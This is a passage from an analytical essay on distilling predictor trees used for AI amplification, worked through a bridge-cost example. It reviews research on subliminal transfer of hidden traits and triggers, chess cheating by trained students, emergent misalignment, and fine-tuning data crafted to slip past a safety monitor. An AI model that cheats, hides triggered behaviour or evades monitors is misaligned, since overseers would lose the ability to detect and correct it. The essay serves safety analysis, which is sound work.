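
This factor is small for ordinary subanswers. For example, a transport economist could easily have notes estimating a bridge's costs and savings. If the probability of such notes existing is 1 in 2, the misaligned AI's share rises from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. The exact figures in the notes are improbable, as the details of any text are, but that matters only if an AI would have been more likely than a person to write them.

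The objection has more force near the top of a deep tree. In the depth-6 tree with five branches, each subanswer in the final context condenses 4,687 calls, or nearly five months of work at ten minutes per call. An economist might well have five such reports if she commissioned them last year, but not if her notes imply she asked for them this morning. So Hubinger and colleagues' argument doesn't seem to rule out all trees, but it does mean that once the subanswers are good enough, the context must include a believable account of where they came from.

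The story that explains where the subanswers came from should probably not involve a language model. A user can ask a predictor a question and use the answer to write the next question without the predictor having to simulate anyone who uses a predictor. But if the predicted economist consults a predictive model, the predictor has to work out that model's output, and that model may be the predictor itself. Crediting the subanswers to her colleagues avoids this problem, but the attribution is false, and it works only if the predictor doesn't detect that.

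### Can a model recognise its own text?

A predictor could recognize that its own output wasn't written by the human it is imitating if it is better at judging text than at writing it. Hubinger and colleagues expect judging to be easier in general, and give factoring large numbers as an example. A model that cannot find the two prime factors of a 617-digit number can still multiply a proposed pair to check it. If the model writes a wrong pair into a mathematician's notes and then reads the notes back, the mistake is evidence that no competent mathematician wrote them.

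They doubt that anyone could hide such evidence from a capable model. They are more hopeful that a model might learn to treat every context as text found on the internet, whatever its actual source, and continue it. Developers also have a commercial reason to want this, because a model that only predicts what it will say next is of little use.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs that a model recognizes its own text by measuring its uncertainty about the next word (entropy). They had Llama-3.1-70B read answers to 20 questions, some written by the model itself and some by four other models. The instruction-tuned version was clearly more certain when it read its own answers, while the base version was about equally certain with all of them. This is encouraging for an undistilled tree, which uses a base model. But the comparison was with text by other AIs,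 so it does not show that a base model mistakes its own text for a person's.

Unfortunately, fine-tuning creates the effect. OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has public checkpoints from each stage of its training. The base model did not react differently to its own text. After supervised fine-tuning it did, but only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. Later training on preferences and rewards extended and strengthened the reaction. G. and Lindsey were surprised that supervised fine-tuning was enough, because the model being trained had not written the examples. Distilling a tree by imitation is also supervised fine-tuning, so it may give the model a way to recognise itself that the original predictor lacked. The effect was nearly absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

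The kind of prose a tree needs may be easy for a tuned model to recognise. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the tuned Llama whether it had written various one-sentence summaries of news articles. The probability of a yes was 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. It was similarly high for a base model's summaries, so the tuned model seems to recognise a family of texts rather than just its own work. When it had written in character, the probability was 0.89 for summaries written as a librarian and 0.05 for those written as a pirate. A predicted economist presumably writes more like the librarian than the pirate.

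Other tests suggest that models are poor at recognising their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text, and most scored below the test's baseline of 90 per cent because they hardly ever said yes. When asked which of the ten had written it, they did little better than chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed, and in one study the models picked the answer they judged best. These failures offer limited reassurance, because a model that cannot say it wrote a text may still predict differently after reading it. G. and Lindsey found that explicit reports about whether a response is the model's own use a different internal mechanism from the change in entropy.

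### Training on text that an AI wrote

In an undistilled tree, the weights stay fixed, so training never corrects the false claim that an economist wrote the notes. Distillation trains the model on thousands of AI-written labels, and a good predictor should learn from them that the author is an AI.

Weak clues could be enough to shift a predictor from predicting people to predicting an AI. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the labels come from an AI instead of people, and each label is 0.1 per cent more likely if an AI wrote it. One round of 10,000 labels multiplies the odds by 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000, bringing them to roughly 2 to 1. A second round brings them to about 48,000 to 1. Training a neural network is not exact Bayesian updating, but it also favours whatever gives the labels more probability, and small differences add up in the same way.

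The human source is therefore the property that distillation damages most directly. In the first round, the original predictor makes all the labels, so they are still predictions of people, although an AI wrote them. From the second round on, the subanswers come from a model trained on AI-written text. If a frozen copy of the original predictor does the splitting and combining, those steps still predict a human, but the subanswers that the predicted human reads and the finished model's single call still come from a model trained on AI-written text.

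How much this matters depends on which AI the model learns to predict. If it learns to predict the output of this particular program, its answers are the ones the laboratory wanted. If it learns only that an AI wrote the text, its answers to unusual questions will depend on how it predicts AIs in general would behave. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even if a predictor correctly identifies the author as a model like itself, it may not predict that this model is aligned.

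Those expectations come partly from what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant, described situations to it, and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 per cent. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AIs, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text, raised it to 51 per cent, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 per cent.

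The added documents described situations similar to those in the test, which makes the 9 per cent rate of misaligned choices less impressive. But on questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent, while those about misaligned AIs made no difference. After further training as assistants, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

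The percentages come from small models choosing between two written options, so they are weak evidence of what a distilled tree would do. They do suggest that whether a model predicts a person or an AI matters in practice, and that a laboratory that expects its model to end up predicting an AI can influence what kind of AI it predicts.

### Answers that depend on each other

The distilled model may be predicting itself. Almost any answer can then be correct, because the model's prediction is also the output it is predicting. An answer that comes true when the model predicts it is called a fixed point, and a question may have several.

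Suppose the economist decides that the bridge would pay for itself if traffic is high. For the question about traffic, she decides that it would be high if the bridge looks set to pay for itself, because firms would then move to the far bank. Each answer defers to the other. Let a be the probability that the model answers "it would pay", and b the probability that it answers "traffic would be high". If each round trains each answer to follow the other, then

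a_new = b and b_new = a

Any pair with a = b reproduces itself. The model can assign any probability from 0 to 1 that the bridge would pay, and training will not correct it.

Voting, which helps against random errors, makes this worse. If the label is the majority of three sampled subanswers, the rule becomes

a_new = 3b² − 2b³

and likewise for b. If both probabilities start at 60 per cent, they reach 99.8 per cent after six rounds. If they start at 40 per cent, they fall to 0.2 per cent. The model becomes almost certain either way, without having learned anything about the bridge.

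Such loops can't occur if every subquestion is strictly smaller than the question it came from. The answers to the smallest questions depend on no others, and they determine the answers to the next smallest, and so on up, so only one set of answers is consistent. Hubinger and colleagues accept that, in theory, amplification carried on without limit has a single fixed point if people always split questions this way.

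In practice, people will sometimes fail to split a question that needs splitting. The traffic question, for example, looks like a good subquestion until somebody asks what traffic depends on. The tree also stops at a fixed depth, even if the questions at the bottom need more splitting. The model then has to guess, and if it guesses what the finished model will say, the guess can pass up through the labels and become true, because the finished model is trained on those labels.

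Even when there is only one fixed point, a few rounds may not reach it. Suppose each answer gives 90 per cent of its weight to the other answer and 10 per cent to independent evidence, which supports a probability c:

a_new = 0.9b + 0.1c

With the same rule for b, the only consistent answer is a = b = c. But if both answers start equally far from c, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining distance. After six rounds, 53 per cent of the original error remains.

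Training in separate rounds gives some protection. If each model predicts only the outputs of earlier models, the first is a predictor trained on human text, and all later answers follow from its outputs. The order is less clear when a program makes labels and trains the model in parallel, as Christiano and colleagues did. Separate rounds also stop helping if an early model predicts the outputs of later ones.

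Hubinger and colleagues worry that when several fixed points exist, early models might settle on the answers that make the world easiest to predict. For example, a prediction that the bridge would lose money would never be tested against real traffic, because the town wouldn't build it. They also raise the possibility that in any procedure that feeds outputs back in, including an undistilled tree, a model with some tendency to plan ahead might split a question into parts with predictable answers instead of useful ones.

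### Is predicting the result any worse than producing it?

Hubinger and colleagues also defend amplification. Suppose a model training on the tree's answers works out that it is part of an amplification process and predicts what the process will eventually produce. The laboratory was going to get that result anyway, so predicting it early should be no worse than waiting for it, and might even save some rounds of training.

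They say the defence fails in two cases. The first is when a model predicts something other than the true result, such as a malign superintelligence pretending to take part in the process. If any model in the series does this, later models that predict the result must include the superintelligence in their predictions, which corrupts the whole series. The second is when early predictions change the result. In the bridge example, a first model that predicts a final verdict of "it would pay" produces subanswers that lead to that verdict.

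The defence therefore works best where the splitting is strict and the answers have only one fixed point. In that case, if training continues long enough, labels based on smaller questions should replace a wrong early guess. Even then, the defence shows only that self-prediction adds no danger to amplification, which leaves open whether the result of amplification is safe.

### Dangerous samples in the training data

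Distillation also changes when a laboratory encounters dangerous samples. Suppose each call has a 1 in 100,000 chance of predicting a misaligned AI. One run of the depth-6 tree then produces 0.23 dangerous samples on average. Making the labels for distillation takes 420,000 calls and produces about four, with only a 1.5 per cent chance of producing none. Eighteen runs of the tree use about as many calls, so the break-even point of 18 queries applies here too. Over 1,000 queries, the tree would produce about 234 dangerous samples, so distillation greatly reduces the number, but each one that reaches the training data can affect every later answer.

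Few of the four would be labels. Five of the seven calls behind each label are answering calls, so on average three of the dangerous samples are subanswers, 0.6 are splits and 0.6 are the labels themselves. A dangerous subanswer enters the training data only if its influence survives the combining step. Call the probability of this s, and assume the worst about splits, namely that a dangerous one always makes the label dangerous. If D_r is the rate of dangerous answers after r rounds and p is the risk per call of the original predictor, then approximately

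D_(r+1) = 5s·D_r + 2p

starting from D_0 = p. If s is 0.1, the rate levels off at about 4p. If s is 0.5, it reaches about 570p after six rounds, which is one answer in 176.

A full tree with the same s would give dangerous answers at the same rate, so a model that imitated it perfectly would add no danger per answer. But the model might imitate it imperfectly and learn, from a few dangerous labels, to predict an AI on questions where the tree would have predicted a person. Training data can pass on hidden traits even when every label looks clean. The formula also assumes that the model adds no new danger between rounds, which is doubtful if training teaches it that an AI wrote the labels.

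### Model collapse and human data

The best-known experiments on training models with their own outputs concern a different danger, the gradual loss of what people actually write. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this for several generations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced it from 115 to 34. Later generations were 20 to 28 points worse when they trained on none of the original text, but only slightly worse when each also trained on a random tenth of it.

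Rare behaviours disappear first when a model is trained on its own outputs. Suppose one economist in 10,000 would ask who paid for the traffic survey. A set of 10,000 labels has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such question, and a model that learned exactly the frequencies in that set would never ask it again. If each of six rounds copied the last in this way, the question would have about a 76 per cent chance of vanishing. This matters for safety because a human source is valuable partly for the unusual person who raises an objection.

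Distilling a tree differs from simple copying because each round uses new questions, and a frozen copy of the original predictor can reintroduce what the trained model has lost if it does the splitting and combining. Warnings about model collapse also differ in what they mean by "collapse". *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argues that the popular account of a coming catastrophe misreads the evidence. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data.

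The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that developers can keep the human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but reports several studies in which accumulating real data reduced it. This may not always be enough, since *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the data, or has correct labels. That is a serious limitation for anyone training on text from the web, but a laboratory that distils its own tree controls the loop and knows which model produced the data.

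However, the laboratory has too little human data of the right kind. Ordinary human text can help the model keep its ability to predict people, but it contains no answers to questions that only a deep tree could answer. The laboratory could pay people to write some of the labels. A label for the lowest level of questions takes seven calls. At ten minutes per call, a person would need a little over an hour to write one, so a tenth of the 10,000 labels would take about 1,200 hours. Each label for a root question would take 3,900 hours, so a tenth of those labels would take 3.9 million hours.

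## What can no longer be checked or limited after distillation?

The text of a predictor tree shows how it reached an answer, and no step requires more than a person could do in that step. Distillation discards this text and packs thousands of steps into one call. It can also change the model in ways that nobody reading the training data would notice.

### Finding the fault in a wrong answer

Suppose a tree with five branches per question and a depth of 6 gives the wrong verdict that the town's bridge would pay for itself, because one call at the bottom put the traffic at 3 million vehicles a year instead of 1.5 million. A reviewer who recognises a wrong answer whenever she sees one can find that error by checking at most 31 of the tree's 19,531 answers. She starts with the final combining call, which contains the root question, five subanswers and the verdict. If the verdict follows from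 the subanswers, either a subanswer is wrong or the subquestions were the wrong ones. She then moves to the call that produced the wrong subanswer and repeats the check until she reaches the traffic figure.

She corrects the figure and reruns the six combining calls above it, which costs about 19 cents at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. A bad split costs more to fix because everything below it has to run again. For a split directly below the root, that means 4,687 calls and about $150.

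Wrong answers are harder to recognise near the top of the tree, where each subanswer condenses months of work. A reviewer with no idea of the right figure can still check whether each combined answer follows from its parts, but she may have to check all 3,906 combining calls, which would take about 650 hours at ten minutes each.

The record also shows where the predicted people made value judgements. Christiano and colleagues point out that combining subanswers usually involves value judgements as well as facts. For instance, an economist adding up the savings from a bridge has to decide whether an hour of a tourist's time is worth as much as a commuter's. A councillor who disagrees can find that decision in the tree and change it.

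The distilled model gives only the verdict. If the councillor asks what traffic figure it assumed, the reply is poor evidence because it comes from a new call. The model might answer 1.5 million because it estimates traffic correctly when asked directly. Running the tree on the same question would record only how the tree reaches its answer. The distilled model also has no line of text where the traffic figure can be corrected, so the laboratory has to train it further, which may change its other answers too.

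### Does the answer depend on the record?

A record is useful for checking only if the answer depends on it. The final combining call includes the root question, so the predictor could continue with whatever economists usually conclude about bridges, without using the five subanswers. The reviewer would then be checking figures that had no effect on the answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by damaging the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed. The experiments used an early Anthropic assistant and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests. In one method, the model wrote out a chain of thought. In another, it wrote subquestions and subanswers in a single context. In the method closest to a predictor tree, it answered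 each subquestion in a separate context and then combined the results.

The researchers inserted a mistake into one step, had the model redo the later steps, and asked for the final answer again. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
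| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the subquestions in separate contexts made the answer depend most on the written steps and least on the user's suggestion, but somewhat reduced accuracy. The suggestion had less influence because the calls that answered the subquestions did not include it. No method produced reasoning that mentioned the suggestion, so a reader could not have detected its influence from the text.

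Even with separate contexts, two thirds of the answers did not change despite the mistake. The model may still have used its subanswers in some of those cases, because it often asked one subquestion for each possible answer, and a mistake about an option it was going to reject anyway might make no difference. A reviewer who finds a wrong figure therefore has to rerun the steps above it to find out whether it caused the wrong verdict.

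These results are old, and they come from a model fine-tuned with human feedback. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that purely pre-trained models might ignore their written reasoning more or less often. The results support splitting work across contexts to keep the written reasoning faithful to how the model reaches its answer, but they don't show how often a tree of plain predictors would ignore its written reasoning.

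As a compromise, the distilled model could write out subquestions and subanswers before its verdict. The output would look like a tree's record, but the model would write all of it in one context, with the council's hopes for a bridge in view throughout. In the 2023 experiment, answers in that format were the most easily swayed of the three formats tested. Training on real tree records might improve them, but the format alone doesn't restore the tree's separate contexts. Models like those of Yu and colleagues learned to skip the intermediate steps, so they leave no written steps to test.

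### Steps too large to review

The step limit kept each prediction human and also made review possible. At ten minutes per call, a reviewer can redo 100 random steps of the depth-6 tree in 17 hours. If 1 per cent of the steps are faulty, she has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. One call to the distilled model replaces all 23,437 steps, about two years of one person's work, and leaves her no smaller steps to sample.

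This matters little for a model distilled from the ten-call bridge tree, because an economist can check its answer by redoing the whole calculation.

The user also loses control over how much ability to request. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions that call for increasing ability, measuring how well the model does under each, and stopping where it no longer improves. With a tree, the user can control this by setting the depth for each question. A distilled model's effective depth is fixed in its weights, so a simple question about upkeep goes to the same model as one that needs six levels of consultation. A laboratory could keep the model from every round and send easier questions to earlier models, but someone would then have to judge how hard each question is.

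The tree's ability doesn't limit the distilled model's ability either. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a safeguard in which a human, helped by an earlier version of the model, inspects each new version. This overseer is always at least as strong as the targets that the new model learned to imitate. But the new model can become stronger than its targets if it finds a much more compact way to do the same thing. Amplification needs that kind of compression to be practical to run, so successful distillation weakens the safeguard. Even a stronger overseer might miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

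Errors also tend to become systematic after distillation. Suppose that 10 towns out of 1,000 get a wrong verdict. If a tree's errors are random, a second run gives wrong verdicts to different towns, and taking the majority of three runs reduces the error rate from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. A distilled model that has never learned about ice damage gives the same wrong verdict to all 10 towns on rivers that freeze, and repeated runs do not correct it.

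The errors of the tree and the distilled model differ in degree. The tree also makes systematic errors, because every call goes to the same predictor, and a model trained by plain imitation can reproduce some of the tree's random variation. But distillation adds another source of systematic error, gaps in the training questions, and it can make chance errors permanent. If only three labels concern frozen rivers and all three happen to be wrong, the model may learn the mistake as a rule. Once found, though, a systematic error is easier to deal with than a chance one, because one fault explains all ten verdicts and the laboratory knows which other towns to warn.

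### Traits that readers cannot see

A laboratory might try to make up for the lost record by reading the training labels before using them. This would catch obvious faults, but the labels can also change a model through patterns that no reader would notice.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl much more often than it did before training. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning instead of numbers.

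Distillation can pass on more serious traits than a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, made a teacher cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board position. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers cheated in at most 7.3 per cent.

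Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained only on numbers, then answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. So training can pass on a rule for when to behave differently, even when neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the data.

Skills also passed from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters in a text, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, and to 59.8 per cent when they trained only some of the layers in both models. A student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6 per cent.

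### Why a shared start matters

Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student begin as the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured this in small base models, which are plain predictors. They trained students on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and counted how often a student came to favour that animal more than every comparison student did.

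When both started from the same model, this happened in 97 per cent of runs, and among those runs the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had the same initial weights but had seen their pre-training data in a different order, it happened in 47 per cent of runs, with a median increase of 6 points. When their initial weights also differed, it happened in 19 per cent, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is less common and much smaller.

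A short calculation shows why. Let θ be the student's weights and θ + δ the teacher's, with δ small. When the student trains on the teacher's answers y to a prompt x, the average push on its weights is

g(x) = Σ P(y | x; θ + δ) · ∇ log P(y | x; θ)

where the sum runs over all answers, and ∇ log P is the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more likely. If δ is zero, the pushes from different answers cancel and g(x) is zero. If δ is small, then approximately

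δ · g(x) ≈ Σ P(y | x; θ) · [δ · ∇ log P(y | x; θ)]²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so on average training moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst at right angles to that direction. This holds whatever the prompt is about, which is why training on number sequences can pass on a preference for owls. If the two models started from different weights, δ is usually large and the approximation no longer applies. Tang and colleagues describe a theoretical account by Cloud and colleagues that reaches the same conclusion. The argument covers only the direction the weights move, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear in the student's output.

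### What a tree can pass on to its own predictor

A predictor that trains on its own tree meets the condition exactly. In the first round, the teacher and student have identical weights. If they also had identical contexts, δ would be zero and the teacher would pass on only sampling noise. This fits the letter-counting experiment, where the student trained on the original model's answers learned nothing from them. The identical weights also mean that any bad tendency the student shares with its teacher was there before distillation began.

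But the teacher writes its answers as a transport economist with a page of notes, while the student sees only the question. Blank and colleagues studied this situation, where the teacher and student share all their weights but only the teacher has an instruction. They found that the instruction affects the teacher much like adding a fixed direction, a "steering vector", to its internal activity. Training teaches the student to add a similar vector to its own. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the change in the trained student removed more than half of the trait.

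A student distilled from a predictor tree might acquire whatever traits the tree's contexts imply about the author. If the notes in those contexts read like the work of an economist who defers to the client paying for the report, the student may learn some deference along with the economics. The undistilled predictor defers only while it continues those notes, but the student might defer on any question, even when the user has mentioned no client.

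The student may acquire a different trait from the one a tester looks for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of naming green more than its probability of naming emerald. In 75.3 per cent of the cases tested, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and the gains tended to fall on related traits. So a test for deference to clients could miss a general readiness to agree with whoever is asking.

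Distilling a tree may transfer less than these experiments did. Blank and colleagues found that instructions whose effect does not resemble a steering vector were not passed on. They also saw subliminal learning only when training adjusted a small added set of weights, but Tang and colleagues produced it in a base model by training all the weights, so training all the weights is not a dependable protection. The form of the labels also matters, and a tree's labels are normally text. Dubiński and colleagues could pass on a new skill, predicting the output of a random neural network, only by training the student on the teacher's probabilities for each word. Training on the words alone taught the student the format of the answers but not how to get them right.

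Rare accidents are also unlikely to spread this way. If four of the 420,000 calls behind the labels predict a misaligned AI, they have very little influence on the 60,000 labels as a whole. In the experiments, every training example came from a teacher with the trait. An attitude implied by the standard contexts is more worrying, because it is present in every label.

From the second round on, the subanswers come from a model that has already changed. If that model also combines them, its hidden patterns go straight into the labels. If a frozen copy of the original predictor combines them instead, it rewrites the text first, which probably filters out many of these patterns. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the data, or shuffling the numbers in it, destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. But in some of the small models Tang and colleagues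 tested, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained even after they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred with the same frequencies.

### What screening misses

Reading the labels more carefully would not solve the problem. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token became under the teacher's trait, and found that five tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the total difference in a sequence. Each of those tokens is an ordinary choice in context. To notice the trait, a person would have to know how likely the model was to write each token without it, and track the differences over thousands of sequences.

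Looking for statistical oddities may not be enough either. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), researchers removed an obvious statistical trace of the teacher's trait from the numbers the teacher generated, and the student learned the trait about as strongly as before. Suppressing the parts of the teacher that put the trait into its output removed only about half of what the student learned.

Text with a readable meaning can also get past a screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to make a small test model misaligned without alerting an automated monitor. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. The paper describes the test as deliberately one-sided, and the monitor resembled only one of the several defences that Anthropic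 uses.

This result shows that passing a screen is weak evidence of safety if the data were selected to pass it. A laboratory that discards the labels its monitor flags, trains on the rest and repeats this for six rounds is selecting data in this way, though far less intensively than a model that practises against the monitor. The result does not show that a tree's labels are likely to be harmful, because nobody is searching for ways past the screen when an honest predictor labels questions about bridges.

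Even a count of the bad labels that slipped through would be a poor guide to the damage, because two batches of tree labels with the same number of bad ones could do very different amounts of harm. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more widely. One selection of 5 per cent of the bad examples produced misaligned answers up to 60 per cent of the time, while another of the same size produced them only 20 per cent of the time.

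### What a new model leaves behind

Distillation can also remove capabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean. They then tried to remove its Korean by training it until its outputs almost exactly matched those of a model trained only on English. But the model kept a latent ability in Korean, which it recovered quickly with a little more training on Korean text.

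A new model with random weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned little beyond what those outputs showed, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers saw the same pattern in arithmetic, where they wanted to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division. They also saw it when they first suppressed the unwanted ability with standard methods and then trained a new model on the suppressed model's outputs.

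A student that started with random weights might not acquire the original predictor's ability to write as a deceiver, because the tree's answers never show that ability. But in the version of distillation that takes less compute, the student starts from the original predictor and keeps its latent abilities, even if nothing the student writes reveals them. This shared starting point also lets hidden traits pass to the student during distillation.

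Starting from random weights costs much more. Christiano and colleagues trained their models this way, and learning even toy tasks took tens of millions of examples. With seven calls per label, ten million tree labels would cost about $2.2 million at the Fable 5.2 price, which would raise the break-even point for the depth-6 tree from 18 queries to about 3,000. A real model would also have to learn language, and questions about bridges and harbours are not enough to teach it that.

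Lee, Foote and colleagues offer a middle course, which is to damage the old weights instead of discarding them. If θ stands for the weights of the model after suppression and N for random noise, the student starts from

θ_start = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 the student keeps the old weights, and with both α and β at 1 it starts from scratch. Training then repairs the damaged student by having it imitate the suppressed model. A larger α costs more compute and makes the removed ability harder to recover. In its strongest form, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. That is a saving compared with full retraining, but it is still far more than a few rounds of ordinary fine-tuning.

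The method also requires the laboratory to know what it wants to remove and to suppress it first. Korean is easy to recognise in a model's outputs, but a tendency to defer to clients is harder to specify. If the answers display that tendency, even a completely new student will learn it.

### Testing one model instead of a tree

In one respect, distillation makes checking easier, because the distilled model is much cheaper to test. Testing it on 10,000 questions costs about $320 at the Fable 5.2 price, while testing the full depth-6 tree on the same questions would cost $7.5 million.

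A competent economist can check a predictor tree one call at a time, but each of the distilled model's answers may take two years to verify. Some tests avoid this wait by checking only for consistency. For example, a tester can change the town's name, or add that the mayor wants a bridge, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the model has a fault, whatever the right verdict is. But consistent answers can still be wrong, as they could be for the ten towns with frozen rivers.

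Cheap testing also makes it possible to look for rare triggers, although the number of questions needed grows quickly as triggers get rarer. Suppose the model has a hidden habit like the one involving French, that the trigger occurs in one question out of 10,000, and that the model responds to it 23.5 per cent of the time. A tester who doesn't know the trigger needs about 128,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. That costs around $4,100, which a laboratory could easily afford, but a person or a program still has to notice the one odd answer.

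If a test reveals a fault, the laboratory can look for its cause in the training data. Redwood Research suggests repeating the distillation without some of the examples to see whether the behaviour changes. In the depth-6 example, retraining the last round on 10,000 labels takes about as much compute as 30,000 calls, or little more than one run of the tree. Tracing a fault to an earlier round takes longer, because removing labels from that round changes the model that helped to make all the later labels.

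Redwood Research also proposes questioning the model during training. If subtly bad examples make a model misaligned, there is probably a stage at which it understands what is wrong with them but is not yet misaligned enough to lie about it. A laboratory distilling a tree could question the model about suspicious labels after each round, before using it to make more labels. This might still fail if the model answers as a human reader of the labels would, because that reader would have missed the problem too.

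## Can most of the saving be kept at a lower price in safety?

Full distillation reduces the depth-6 tree from 23,437 calls to one, but a laboratory can stop well short of that and still save nearly all the money. A method that needed 937 calls would cost $30 per answer instead of $750, and one that needed 37 would cost $1.18. A laboratory can also save a lot of money without training anything.

### Storing answers

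The simplest saving is to answer each question only once. In the ferry town's tree, the traffic question appears under savings. In a deeper tree it would also appear under upkeep, because heavy traffic wears out the road surface. A program that stores the first answer can give it to every branch that needs it. The tree then becomes a graph, and its cost depends on the number of distinct questions. If n_k is the number of distinct questions at level k, the number of calls is

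N = n_d + 2(n_0 + n_1 + … + n_(d−1))

N is 23,437 if every question in the depth-6 tree is different, but drops to 237 if no level has more than 25 distinct questions. It may be fairly close to 237 when the tree is used to reason about a single bridge, because many branches involve the same few facts. There is no saving when the tree is used to read an archive of 15,625 pages, because each leaf concerns a different page.

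In *DeFT-RAG*, Kang and Li (2026) measured how often subquestions repeat. Their system answers questions that require several facts from different documents, and it kept one store of subanswers across 1,000 such questions. The store supplied 23.1 per cent of the subanswers with no loss of accuracy. This reduced model calls by only 12.9 per cent, because the model still had to write each subquestion before the program could look it up.

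In a deep tree, a stored answer can save much more, because it replaces everything below the question. If 23.1 per cent of the questions at every level had stored answers, the effective branching factor would fall from 5 to about 3.85, and the depth-6 tree would need about 5,500 calls. If all the repeats were at the leaves, it would still need about 19,800. Nobody seems to have measured where repeats occur in a deep tree, and they may be rare. *KGCache* (2026) reports tests of a store of retrieved background, rather than answers, on two sets of questions about a database of linked facts. No question repeated word for word, and matching by similarity found something reusable at most 8.2 per cent of the time.

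Stored answers are safe to reuse only if each question makes sense on its own. "What would upkeep cost per year?" refers to the bridge in one branch and might refer to the ferry in another. Kang and Li therefore have the model name everything a subquestion is about. Similarly, with a prompt in *Recursive Language Models*, the model plans a graph of self-contained questions, and each verified answer is copied word for word into the later questions that depend on it.

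The program also has to recognise when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that reusing a stored answer whenever the similarity between questions exceeded a fixed threshold could produce about ten times as many wrong answers as the operator had allowed. Their method stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations of data and limit that they tested. It still sends the model a random share φ of the questions it could have answered from the store. If A of these audits reveal a wrong stored answer, about A(1 − φ)/φ wrong answers have reached users. With φ at 5 per cent, three such audits imply about 57 wrong answers. In a tree, an audit takes one call at a leaf but 4,687 calls just below the root, where a wrong match would do the most damage.

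Storing answers keeps all five safety properties. It also reduces the risk of predicting a misaligned AI, because there are fewer calls. If each call carries an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk for 5,500 calls is about 5 per cent instead of 21. But one wrong traffic figure now reaches every branch that uses it, whereas separate calls might have given different figures and exposed the error.

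### Leaving branches out

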